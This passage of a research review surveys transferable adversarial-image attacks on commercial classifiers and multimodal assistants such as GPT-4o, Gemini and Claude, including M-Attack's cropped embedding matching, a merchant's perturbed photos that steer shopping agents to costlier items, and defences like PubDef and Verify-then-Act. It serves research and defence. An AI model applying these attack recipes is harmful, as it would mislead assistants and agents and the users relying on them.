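| FGSM transfers at least as well as PGD, and PGD at least as well as CW | Held |
| Simpler proxies work better | Did not hold for depth |
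| VGG proxies transfer to all targets, others mostly within their own family | Did not hold: no architecture dominated |
| A larger limit on the change per pixel greatly helps | Partly held: the overall size of the change mattered more |
| A bigger lead for the wrong class in the proxy's raw scores helps | Did not hold: a bigger lead in probability was a better guide |

The findings in the third row contradict each other less than they seem to, because Demontis and colleagues varied the regularisation, while Mao's team compared models by their number of layers. Mao's team also confirmed, on a model of their own, another of Demontis's findings, that attacks transfer better where the target's gradient is large.

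### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Both studies are now dated, because attacks have improved and the companies may have replaced their models. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that Mao's team tried only conventional attacks published before 2017. Newer attacks also take many steps, but they randomly transform the image before each step so that the perturbation doesn't depend on details of one proxy.

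The most thorough retest is in the 2026 revision of *S4ST* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), whose attack mainly rescales the image at random. On laboratory models, a plain iterative attack with one ResNet-50 as proxy made other convolutional networks give the chosen label 1.3% of the time. Adding S4ST's transformations raised this to 92.3%. Mao's finding that single-step attacks beat iterative ones therefore applies to older attacks, not to all iterative attacks.

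The team then tested targeted attacks on Google, Microsoft Azure and Baidu, using 100 images for each of five target labels and a perturbation budget of 16/255, well below Mao's.

| Targeted success | Google | Azure | Baidu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 55.0% | 66.8% | 87.0% | 69.6% |
| Several proxies | 86.0% | 93.0% | 96.0% | 91.7% |

An attack counted as a success if the chosen label, or one the team had listed as equivalent, appeared anywhere in the response. On Google the equivalents included "snout" for hippopotamus and "sign" for street sign, and an unaltered picture of a dog could plausibly get "snout". When the team checked unaltered images on Baidu, none counted as a success, but the only label accepted there for hippopotamus was the Chinese word for it, and they did not run this check on the other services. The figures for Google and Azure may therefore be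 somewhat too high, though they are still far above any in Mao's study.

Earlier tests on Google show how much success rates can depend on what counts as success. *StyLess* (2023) reports a rate of 85.2%, but it counted any change to the top label. In *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022), the paper's new attack succeeded 61% of the time when the target was "bulldog" and the label "dog" was accepted, but 23% of the time when the target was "parachute" and only that label was accepted.

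Errors on unaltered images can distort the results even more. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports accuracy before and after attack on four Chinese services. Tencent's answers counted as correct for only 47.0% of the unaltered images, and an attack from 2023 reduced this to 17.5%. Reporting only the accuracy after the attack could give a success rate of 82.5%, although the error rate was already 53% before it. The same attack still had a large effect across all four services, cutting average accuracy from 60.3% to 22.9%.

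One way around this is to attack only images that the service first labels correctly. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) does this using a vision transformer, a newer type of network, as the proxy, and reports 86% success on Baidu and 80% on Aliyun. It used only 50 images, so its six-point lead over the weakest competing attack on Aliyun is a difference of three images. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) adds a stricter test on Baidu, in which the correct label must disappear from the top five, but it used only 60 images. None of these retests covered Amazon or gender classification.

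*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an attack that needs no proxy. It queries Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga directly, though this gives those companies traffic to monitor.

The evidence on defences comes from laboratory models. The *S4ST* attack kept a high success rate even under JPEG compression strong enough to badly damage the models' normal accuracy. Adversarial training was a better defence. Against the model with the strongest adversarial training, attacks built on a single ResNet-50 proxy produced the attacker's chosen label only 2.2% of the time, though the model still mislabelled 31.0% of the images it had previously got right. With several proxies, these figures rose to 4.5% and 36.3%.

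## Public image encoders used against commercial multimodal assistants

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions about an image in ordinary sentences. Unlike a commercial image classifier, they don't choose from a list of labels, so the attacker tries to change what the assistant describes. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, divide a typical model of this kind into three parts. An encoder f turns the image I into vectors, a projector M converts these into a form that a language model can use, and the language model L writes an answer y from them and the user's question T:

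y = L(M(f(I)), T)

The companies don't disclose which encoders they use, but many encoders are public. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on a huge collection of captioned images. Training moves the vector for each image, called its embedding, towards the embedding of its caption and away from those of other captions. Images with similar content therefore get embeddings that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them.

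An attacker can alter a photograph of a dog until its CLIP embedding resembles that of a photograph of a cake, and then upload it to an assistant. Zhang and colleagues point out that this works only if the alteration changes the output of the assistant's own encoder and that change passes through the projector and the language model to affect the answer.

### Matching embeddings with random crops

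Early attacks of this kind mostly failed on commercial assistants. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, examined the failures and found that the perturbations looked much like uniform noise, with few recognisable details of the target image. Their own attack, M-Attack, looks for a perturbation δ of the source image x that maximises

(1/m) Σⱼ cos(fⱼ(C(x + δ)), fⱼ(C′(x_t)))

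where x_t is the target image, f₁ to f_m are public encoders, and no pixel value may change by more than ε. C and C′ are random crops that keep between half and all of an image and enlarge the result to full size. The attack draws new crops at each of 300 gradient steps.

Without crops of the source image, the optimisation reached the highest similarity on the proxies but the lowest success on the assistants, because the perturbation had overfitted to the proxies and to one exact framing of the image. With crops, large parts of the image must each resemble the target, so the perturbation gains details of the target, especially near the centre, where most crops overlap. Randomly shifting or rotating the image also worked fairly well, but changing its colours did not. Cropping the target image made little difference.

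Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *On Success and Simplicity* for attacks on models that match images to captions. The more complicated objectives they tried mainly raised success on the proxy and hardly helped on other models.

Li's team used three CLIP-type encoders as proxies and tested 100 images on each assistant. Success rates depended heavily on the perturbation budget:

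| Largest change to a pixel value | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

At 16/255, the best earlier attack in their comparison reached 42%, 48% and 23%. M-Attack also succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4.5 and 94% on o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. On Claude 3.7, it succeeded 35% of the time with extended thinking and 37% without it, so reasoning gave no clear protection there either. Li and colleagues suggest that the models reason only in text, after the same vision components have misrepresented the image.

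A perturbation budget of 16/255 can leave visible traces. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a test in which participants judged about 30% of M-Attack's images to be perturbed. In an example from the same paper, OpenAI's o3 zoomed in on the centre of an altered image and described it as "glitchy", but its final answer was still close to the target.

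### How the judge's threshold changes the success rate

Because the assistant answers in free text, Li's team needed a way to decide whether an answer matched the target. They had the assistant describe both the altered image and the target image, then asked a language model to rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.3 counted as a success. They told the model to give scores between 0.3 and 0.5 to descriptions that share a general theme but are not highly similar. The headline success rate of over 90% therefore includes answers that never name the target's main subject.

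They also ran the attack on 1,000 images and reported success at several thresholds:

| Minimum score | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 23.4% | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

The middle rows are probably the fairest measure of a targeted attack, because a score of 0.5 requires the same subject and 0.9 nearly the same description.

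As a check on the judge, the researchers wrote several keywords for each target image by hand and counted how many appeared in the assistant's description. On GPT-4o, 82% of the descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords, 54% matched at least half, and 13% matched all. Some of the loosest matches may be coincidences, since an older attack that almost never succeeded by the judge's standard still scored 8% on the loosest keyword test at each budget (4, 8 and 16).

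Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, retested M-Attack with different images and a different judging procedure. At 16/255, GPT-4o's answer was wrong for 87% of the images but matched the attacker's target for only 47%. Targeted success was 45% on Gemini 2.0 and 7% on Claude 3.5. At 8/255, targeted success on GPT-4o was 4%, compared with 82% in Li's test. Wang's team used 100 gradient steps at this budget instead of 300, so the judging isn't the only difference.

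The paper's own attack aims at several generated images of the target at once and also matches features from the encoder's intermediate layers. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, it raised targeted success to 79%, 67% and 26% on the same three assistants. With a limit of 8/255, the rates were 20%, 8% and 3%.

### Results on newer assistants

Later studies often use a stricter threshold. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), for example, counts only scores above 0.5. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports results at a threshold of 0.8, for M-Attack and for a new attack called PRAF-Attack:

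| Target | M-Attack | PRAF-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 5.7% | 25.5% |
| Claude 4.6 | 9.3% | 25.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 13.2% | 30.7% |

M-Attack's 22.4% success rate on GPT-4o is close to the 23.4% that Li and colleagues found at the same threshold, which makes the two studies easier to compare. On OpenAI's models, the attack's success rate fell from 22.4% on GPT-4o to 2.1% on GPT-5.4. On Anthropic's models it seems to have risen, from 1.7% on Claude 3.5 in Li's test to 13.2% on Claude 4.7. Newer models are therefore not always harder to attack. Since the encoders are secret, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI changed its encoder, its image processing or its training.

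PRAF-Attack recovers much of the lost performance, but the comparison isn't entirely fair to M-Attack. By default, M-Attack uses three CLIP-type encoders, while PRAF-Attack adds two other public models, InternVL3-1B and DINOv2, so some of its advantage may come from the extra proxies. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) controls for this by giving all but one of the attacks it compares the same five proxies.

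### Why several proxies work better than one

Demontis's first-order account helps to explain why extra proxies matter. Suppose every model's gradient consists of a part that all models share and a part of its own, and that the separate parts point in unrelated directions. If all the gradients have the same length, any two of them then have the same cosine, r. An attacker who averages the gradients of k proxies keeps the shared part in full, while the separate parts partly cancel out. The cosine between the average and the target's gradient is

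r / √(r + (1 − r)/k)

With r = 0.1, this gives 0.10 for one proxy, 0.13 for two, 0.16 for three and 0.18 for four. Each added proxy helps less than the one before, and the value can never exceed √r, or 0.32, however many the attacker adds.

In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) found this pattern in an attack on shopping agents, assistants that use a web shop on a user's behalf. They built 200 simulated shop pages, each with a cheap item and an expensive one, and told the agent to respect a price limit or buy the cheapest item. The attacker is a merchant who alters only the photograph of the expensive item, by at most 8/255, and succeeds if the agent clicks on that item.

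The perturbation has two aims. One is to make the proxies, which are complete open multimodal models, output the screen coordinates of the expensive item. The other is to move the photograph's embedding towards the average embedding of 500 images of cheap goods, such as pens and storage boxes. Success on GPT-4o rose with the number of proxies:

| Proxies | Success on GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 13% |
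| LLaVA-1.6 | 16% |
| Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6 | 41% |
| With MiniGPT-4 added | 43% |
| With InternVL added, apparently as a fourth proxy | 45% |

GPT-4o chose the expensive item on 2% of the unaltered pages. Trying both the Qwen-VL and LLaVA attacks on each page would have succeeded on at most 29% of pages, even if the two attacks had worked on entirely different pages. Joint optimisation against both proxies exceeded that limit, so it must have found perturbations that worked where neither single-proxy attack did. Success is also all-or-nothing, so a modest improvement in the direction of the perturbation can change the agent's choice for many images.

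Most of the benefit came from the second proxy. The rise from 41% to 45% is about eight pages out of 200, too few to establish how much the later proxies add. Qian and Kang call their percentages descriptive, not formal statistical estimates. They also had GPT-4o choose in a single step and assumed that the attacker knew the page layout. Results could differ for a live agent that takes several steps or a shop that rearranges its pages.

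The choice of proxies matters as well as their number. CLIP encoders cut an image into square patches, and the three in M-Attack used patches 14, 16 and 32 pixels wide. Li's team removed one encoder at a time:

| Proxies | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| Without the 32-pixel encoder | 91% | 81% | 3% |
| Without the 16-pixel encoder | 85% | 76% | 17% |
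| Without the 14-pixel encoder | 66% | 39% | 17% |

The 26% for Claude differs from the earlier 29% because the optimisation used a different step size. The attack on Claude depended mainly on the encoder with the coarsest patches, while the attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini depended on the one with the finest. Replacing one CLIP encoder with BLIP-2, a different kind of public model, improved the attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini but not the one on Claude. An attacker who sends no test queries can't know which combination of encoders will work well against a new assistant.

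### How much different encoders have in common

Averaging across proxies cannot remove a quirk they all share, so an attacker who uses only CLIP models may exploit something peculiar to CLIP. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, looked for such quirks by measuring the cosine similarity between the gradients of a CLIP proxy and those of three other public models that match images with text.

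The researchers optimised perturbations on ordinary photographs, on random noise and on the average of all the images in a data set. Noise and the average image have almost no recognisable content, so perturbations made from them should mostly reflect the proxy's own characteristics. When added to real photographs, these perturbations still fooled the proxy and transferred fairly well to another CLIP model with a different architecture, but they did much worse on ALBEF and TCL, two models from outside the CLIP family. The proxy's gradients were also better aligned with those of ALBEF and TCL on ordinary photographs than on noise or the average image.

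Yu's team then used the average image to estimate the CLIP-specific direction and subtracted it from the gradient at each step. They report better transfer, especially to unrelated models.

Zhang and colleagues compared which image patches matter most to different models. They took the most important 20% for each model and measured the overlap between two models as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap between CLIP encoders and SigLIP, a similar public encoder trained with a different objective, was 0.095 to 0.156. Two random sets would score about 0.11, so the models agreed little more than they would by chance. The overlap between CLIP encoders and LLaVA, a complete multimodal model that itself uses a CLIP encoder, was also about 0.11. The patches that matter to an encoder are evidently not always the ones that matter to the final answer.

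Zhang's team raised the overlap with LLaVA to 0.223 by looking for the patches most relevant to a caption of the image. They concentrated their perturbations on these patches.

Small perturbations may not transfer even between closely related models. In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) made adversarial images on one CLIP model and tested them on CLIP models with other architectures. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, the other models kept most of their accuracy, although none had been adversarially trained. M-Attack's usual budget is 16 times larger, and its success also fell sharply at smaller budgets.

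In a preliminary test, Qian and Kang's attack had a success rate of 82% against CLIP, 52% against EVA-CLIP (a close relative), 45% against SigLIP and 39% against InternViT. An assistant whose encoder is not of the CLIP type may therefore be harder to attack with CLIP-based proxies, though far from safe. The 82% matches their result for an attacker with full access to the agent, so part of the drop for the other encoders may come from losing that access. They describe these figures, too, as indicative only.

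### Controlling the answer is harder than changing the description

Attacks meant to control what a model writes have been much less successful. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) looked for images that would make multimodal models comply with harmful requests. The images they found worked on the open models used to create them but rarely on other models, even when the researchers optimised an image on several models at once. Transfer partly succeeded between very similar models, such as versions of one model from different stages of training.

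M-Attack's results don't contradict this, because its goal is easier. It aims to make the assistant describe the wrong thing when asked to describe an image, which only requires changing the information that reaches the language model. Controlling the text itself also requires a particular response from the language model, and two language models may respond differently to the same visual information. This probably explains much of the difference in results, though the studies also use different models and measures of success.

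The shopping attack falls in between. It aims at a specific action, and it transferred to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 in 35% to 41% of cases. But it also changes the encoder's embedding of the product, and the agent was already supposed to click on one of two items. In tests with full access to an agent, aiming only at the click succeeded 45% of the time, changing only the embedding succeeded 39% of the time, and doing both succeeded 82% of the time. Qian and Kang did not report how well the click part transfers on its own. With a single proxy, their attack on GPT-4o did worse than a visible "Best Deal" label, which worked 19% of the time.

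An attacker doesn't always need to control the text, because a wrong description alone can cause damage. For example, a shopping agent might misjudge a product, or a content filter might classify a forbidden image as harmless.

### Input processing, robust encoders and separate checks

Qian and Kang compared several defences on an open shopping agent, with the attacker having full access to the undefended model:

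| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on unaltered pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 96% |
| JPEG compression | 72% | 94% |
| Blurring | 68% | 92% |
| Robust-CLIP | 58% | 93% |
| AdPO | 53% | 95% |
| Verify-then-Act | 12% | 88% |
| Verify-then-Act with Robust-CLIP | 9% | 87% |

Compression and blurring remove fine detail, but M-Attack and its successors build larger shapes into the image. Wang, Luo and colleagues used open models to test their attack against JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, and two methods that try to clean the image with a neural network. They report that it kept a higher targeted success rate than earlier attacks.

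Robust-CLIP is an adversarially trained version of CLIP, and AdPO trains the multimodal model to prefer better answers to worse ones. Both defences worked better than processing the image, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time. Qian and Kang suspect that robust training mainly protects against perturbations that make an embedding unnatural, whereas their attack moves it towards the embeddings of real, cheap products.

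Robust training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Fu and colleagues trained one CLIP model on adversarial images, using the answers of a second, unmodified CLIP model as training targets. This made the first model more robust without the computation needed to make the second one robust too, but the first model's accuracy on unaltered photographs of food fell from 75% to 61%. They then added an initial phase of slower training and regularly mixed the weights from that phase back in, which preserved most of the accuracy.

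Verify-then-Act adds a component outside the model that checks, before the agent clicks, whether the item satisfies the user's conditions, for example by reading the price and comparing it with the limit. The altered photograph may still mislead the agent about the product, but it doesn't change the price. The check lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by eight points. It also depends on reading the price correctly, and Qian and Kang warn that an attacker could target the text-recognition software next. Their table has no results for an attacker who adapted to the check.

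Agents can also avoid relying on the screenshot for prices. In a preliminary comparison, the attack succeeded 82% of the time against agents that saw only a screenshot, 52% against agents that also received the page's underlying text and structure, and 13% against agents that used only the text and structure. In a separate test, more precise instructions lowered the success rate from 95% when the user asked for "the best deal" to 68% when the user asked for an item strictly under $50.

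## A defence trained against the public models themselves

If attackers develop their attacks on public models, a company can download the same models, run the attacks itself and train its own classifier to resist them. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to image classifiers. Its training method reduces accuracy on clean images much less than adversarial training does, but it protects only against a narrowly defined attacker.

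### The attacker PubDef is meant to stop

This attacker can download every public model trained for the same task as the target and run any known attack algorithm on it, but can't train or fine-tune a model. They can send the target a few altered images, but not the long series of queries needed to refine an attack by trial and error.

Each assumption depends on protection outside the model. Keeping the weights secret rules out white-box attacks. Rate limits, monitoring for suspicious series of queries, and returning a label without a score hinder attackers who rely on queries. For a face login or a malware scanner, a single failed attempt may get the attacker caught. The assumption that the attacker can't train a model has the weakest support. A company can keep its own training data secret, but otherwise Sitawarin's team rely on the attacker having no suitable data set, or on training costing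 more than the attack would earn.

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* that this attacker is weaker than the usual one in transfer research, who can freely train a proxy. They chose it because the attack needs the fewest resources, so they expect it to be the most common, and because measures outside the model can't stop it.

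### A game with a finite list of attacks

With *s* public models and *a* attack algorithms, the attacker can choose from *s*·*a* attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues treat this choice as a game in which the defender's payoff is the target's accuracy under attack and the attacker's payoff is the negative of that accuracy.

In their first version, the defender also chooses from a short list of models. They combined four public models with one algorithm, PGD, to get four attacks, and trained one target model against each. They then measured every target's accuracy under every attack, which gave a four-by-four payoff table. Each target did well against the attack it had been trained on. But if the defender always used the same target, the attacker would pick the attack that it handles worst. Both sides therefore do best to choose at random, with probabilities that linear programming can find. At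 this equilibrium, the target's accuracy averages 73.0%.

The average is so low because a defender choosing at random usually has the wrong target in place. Suppose, for illustration, that each target were 97% accurate against its own attack and 65% accurate against the other three. The right target would be in place a quarter of the time, so accuracy would average (97 + 3 × 65)/4 = 73%.

In the second version, the defender can train a single model on all four attacks. This model was 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% accurate against them, so learning to resist one attack seems to interfere little with resisting another. But when the defender can choose any weights, the theorem behind the first equilibrium no longer applies, and there is no known efficient way to find the best strategy, so the team settled for methods that worked well in practice.

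### The training loss and the choice of proxies

PubDef trains a classifier f to minimise the average over the training images of

L(f(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ·L(f(xᵢ), y)

where x is a clean image, y is its correct label, xᵢ is the version of the image that attack i produces, and the weights πᵢ add up to 1. Adversarial training instead looks for the most damaging image anywhere within the perturbation budget, and has to repeat the search as the classifier's weights change. PubDef's altered images depend only on the public models, so a company can make them in advance. For a training run of 50 passes through the data, Sitawarin's team estimate that PubDef takes as long as 26 passes of adversarial training. Making the altered images accounts for 16 of the 26, and the company can reuse them for later models.

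Training against every public model was unnecessary. Using up to 24 proxies instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one percentage point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount. Variety in how the proxies had been trained mattered more. The team used one proxy from each of four groups of public models: ordinary training, adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel, adversarial training with a limit on the straight-line distance, and training to withstand corrupted images. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they found hardly any public models trained with the straight-line limit, so they used three proxies.

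The table shows what happened on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, when they left out one group:

| Proxy left out | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|
| None | 88.6% |
| Ordinary training | 83.4% |
| Adversarial training, limit per pixel | 80.6% |
| Adversarial training, straight-line limit | 60.1% |
| Training against corruption | 56.9% |

The choice of model within each group also matters. The team normally took the most robust one. Picking one at random instead gave an average of 77.3%.

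### Results against 264 attacks

Sitawarin's team tested PubDef on three data sets, using 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms on each. Half of the public models had ordinary training and half had some form of robust training. The results below are for the most damaging of the 264 combinations of model and algorithm, as if the attacker had known which one to use. The team compared PubDef with the most robust adversarially trained model of the same architecture on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models.

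| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | Under attack | CIFAR-100: clean | Under attack | ImageNet: clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

The paper's text gives an ImageNet accuracy under attack of 62.3% instead of 63.0%. The 62.3% comes from giving all attacks equal weight πᵢ, and the 63.0% from giving more weight to attacks that currently cause a higher loss.

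PubDef's clean accuracy is impressive, but its lead under attack on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet may be overstated. The paper's lists of public models for these data sets appear to include the adversarially trained models it compares PubDef with. If the team didn't exclude attacks computed on the same model they were tested against, the strongest "transfer" attack on each comparison model was really a white-box attack. The ImageNet comparison model's accuracy fell from 63.0% to 36.2% under attack, which would be a surprisingly large drop for a real transfer attack. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested LGV, a strong transfer attack, on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255. It succeeded 87.39% of the time against an undefended model, but only 2.17% of the time against a defence from the same 2020 paper as PubDef's comparison model. The CIFAR-10 comparison doesn't seem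 to have this problem, and PubDef leads there by 19.8 points.

The classifiers had trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks, all using PGD. Between the worst attack seen in training and the worst of all the attacks, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.6% on CIFAR-10, from 52.6% to 50.8% on CIFAR-100, and from 70.6% to 63.0% on ImageNet. A company might therefore not have to retrain every time someone publishes a new model. However, the test wasn't entirely independent of training, because the team used attacks from all the public models to check their choice of proxies, and replaced one proxy on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet as a result.

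Attacking several proxies at once worked no better on CIFAR-10 than attacking one. The strongest multi-proxy attack left the classifier with 91.7% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the strongest single-proxy attack. The team tried only ensembles that averaged the proxies' raw scores. More elaborate ensembles might do better, since extra proxies helped against commercial assistants.

Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that PubDef works against new attacks because transferred perturbations occupy only a small part of the space of possible perturbations. Perturbations made on different adversarially trained proxies pointed in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.23 or 0.24 within each group. But the average for proxies with ordinary training was only 0.04, so similarity of direction doesn't explain why training against one of these ordinary proxies protects against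 the others.

### Attackers who send queries or train a proxy

PubDef does badly if the attacker can query the target at length. The Square attack changes random square patches of an image and uses the target's scores to decide which changes to keep. Sitawarin's team ran it on CIFAR-10, with and without an existing defence that adds random noise to every query:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | After 100 queries | After 1,000 queries |
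|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| Adversarial training with noise | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef with noise | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

Adding noise mostly protects PubDef against attacks that use long series of queries, but it lowers PubDef's clean accuracy by 7.2 points and reduces its lead over adversarial training from 10.8 points to 3.9. A company that wants to keep the full lead has to stop these series of queries in some other way.

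Hiding the scores gives only limited protection. With 1,000 queries that returned only labels, an attack called HopSkipJump fooled PubDef's CIFAR-10 classifier with an average change of 0.047 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same attack needed an average change of 0.028 against the undefended model and 0.154 against the adversarially trained one. If the weights leak, a white-box PGD attack with enough steps reduces PubDef's accuracy to zero.

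An attacker might also train a proxy, either on data labelled by hand or on the target's outputs. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that a determined and well-funded attacker could probably do this and might get past the defence, but they give no figure for the damage. Since the training method is public, such an attacker could apply PubDef to the proxy. Wu and colleagues' pairwise checkers lost most of their protection against untargeted attacks once the attacker had exact copies of them.

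The tests also leave out target models that keep frozen layers from a public model. If a company trains only the later layers, its model may not be able to learn much resistance to attacks.

### Robust public models as proxies

Adversarially trained models are themselves public, so an attacker can use them as proxies. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks across 181 models, using both defended and undefended proxies. The defended models came from RobustBench. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. These are the targets' average error rates:

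| Target | No attack | Undefended proxy | Defended proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

Attackers do better when the proxy and the target are either both defended or both undefended. The averages include some weak attacks. Against defended targets on CIFAR-10, the best individual attack added 4.6 points to the error rate with an undefended proxy and 17.2 points with a defended one. Most tests of transfer attacks use only undefended proxies, so they make defended models look safer than they are.

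Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) concluded more broadly in *Defense That Attacks* that adversarially trained proxies work better against both ordinary and adversarially trained targets. They averaged results over four proxies and eight targets of each kind, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Attacks built on ordinary proxies left ordinary targets with 32.88% accuracy, while those built on adversarially trained proxies left them with 26.58%. For adversarially trained targets, the figures were 48.09% and 13.16%.

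The two studies therefore agree about defended targets and disagree about ordinary ones. An earlier experiment probably explains the disagreement. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, made targeted images on published versions of ResNet-50 that differed in how strong their adversarial training had been. They measured its strength by the largest straight-line change the model had trained to resist. With the attack loss that usually worked best, these were the success rates against targets without adversarial training:

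| Target | Ordinary proxy | Slightly robust proxy (0.1) | More robust proxy (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Some robustness made the proxy much better, but too much made it worse. Springer's team suggest that a very robust network ignores many of the fragile features that ordinary networks rely on, so an attack built on it does not alter those features. They found that attacks on adversarially trained targets became substantially more successful as the proxy's robustness increased. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) attribute the benefit of mild adversarial training to a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity, two of the factors in Demontis's account of transfer.

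Awad's team trained their proxies to resist changes of only 2/255, so they probably count as slightly robust. Fenaux and colleagues took their defended proxies from a ranking that tests resistance to larger changes. They found that the exact robustness of a defended proxy mattered little, but they were comparing attacks on defended targets.

The 13.16% figure also makes adversarial training look weaker than it is, because the attack could change each pixel by up to 16/255, eight times the change the targets were trained to resist. In the same paper, white-box attacks limited to 5/255 already left every adversarially trained model below 13% accuracy, so a much higher limit would certainly do serious damage. At 4/255 on ImageNet, Djilani and colleagues found that robust proxies raised attack success by an average of 6.49 percentage points. The largest gain they highlight was for BASES, an attack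 that uses the target's answers to adjust each proxy's weight. Its success rate against the most robust models rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. Adversarial training therefore still stops most transfer attacks that stay within the limits it is designed for.

PubDef's tests cover attackers with robust proxies, because half of the 24 public models had robust training. The defence has to train against robust models too, because the results with one group left out of training show that a company that trained only against ordinary public models would be open to attack by anyone who downloaded a robust one.

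### Whether to keep the defence secret

If attackers gain from matching the target, a company might want to hide whether it has defended its model. Fenaux and colleagues estimated the value of this secrecy with a second game. The defender chooses a defended or an undefended target, and the attacker chooses a defended or an undefended proxy. For VNI-FGSM, one of the stronger attacks, the target's error rates on ImageNet were:

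| Attacker's proxy | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who announces the choice should announce a defended model. The attacker then uses a defended proxy, and the error rate is 36.41%. A defender who keeps the choice secret can do slightly better by sometimes using the undefended model. Let q be the probability of doing so. The attacker has no reason to prefer either proxy when

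58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

which gives q = 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%. Secrecy is therefore worth 0.34 points. On CIFAR-10, with the same attack, the defender should always defend, and secrecy is worth nothing. Across all nine attacks and both data sets, disclosure cost the defender something in 11 of 18 cases, but never more than 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the attacks, the cost was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

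Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security. Their figures support this, but the harm is very small and comes from giving up the random choice of model, not from disclosure itself. The defender could publish the 21.5% probability and lose nothing, as long as the attacker couldn't tell which model would handle a given image. Secrecy helps more against an attacker who guesses wrong. An attacker who assumed the ImageNet target was undefended would use an undefended proxy and cause an error rate of 30.01% instead of 36.41%. But a company can't rely on that mistake, since trying both kinds of proxy takes only two downloads and a few queries.

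## Copying language services by fine-tuning BERT

In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) tested how well an attacker with no real examples of the task can copy a text service by fine-tuning a public model on the service's answers.

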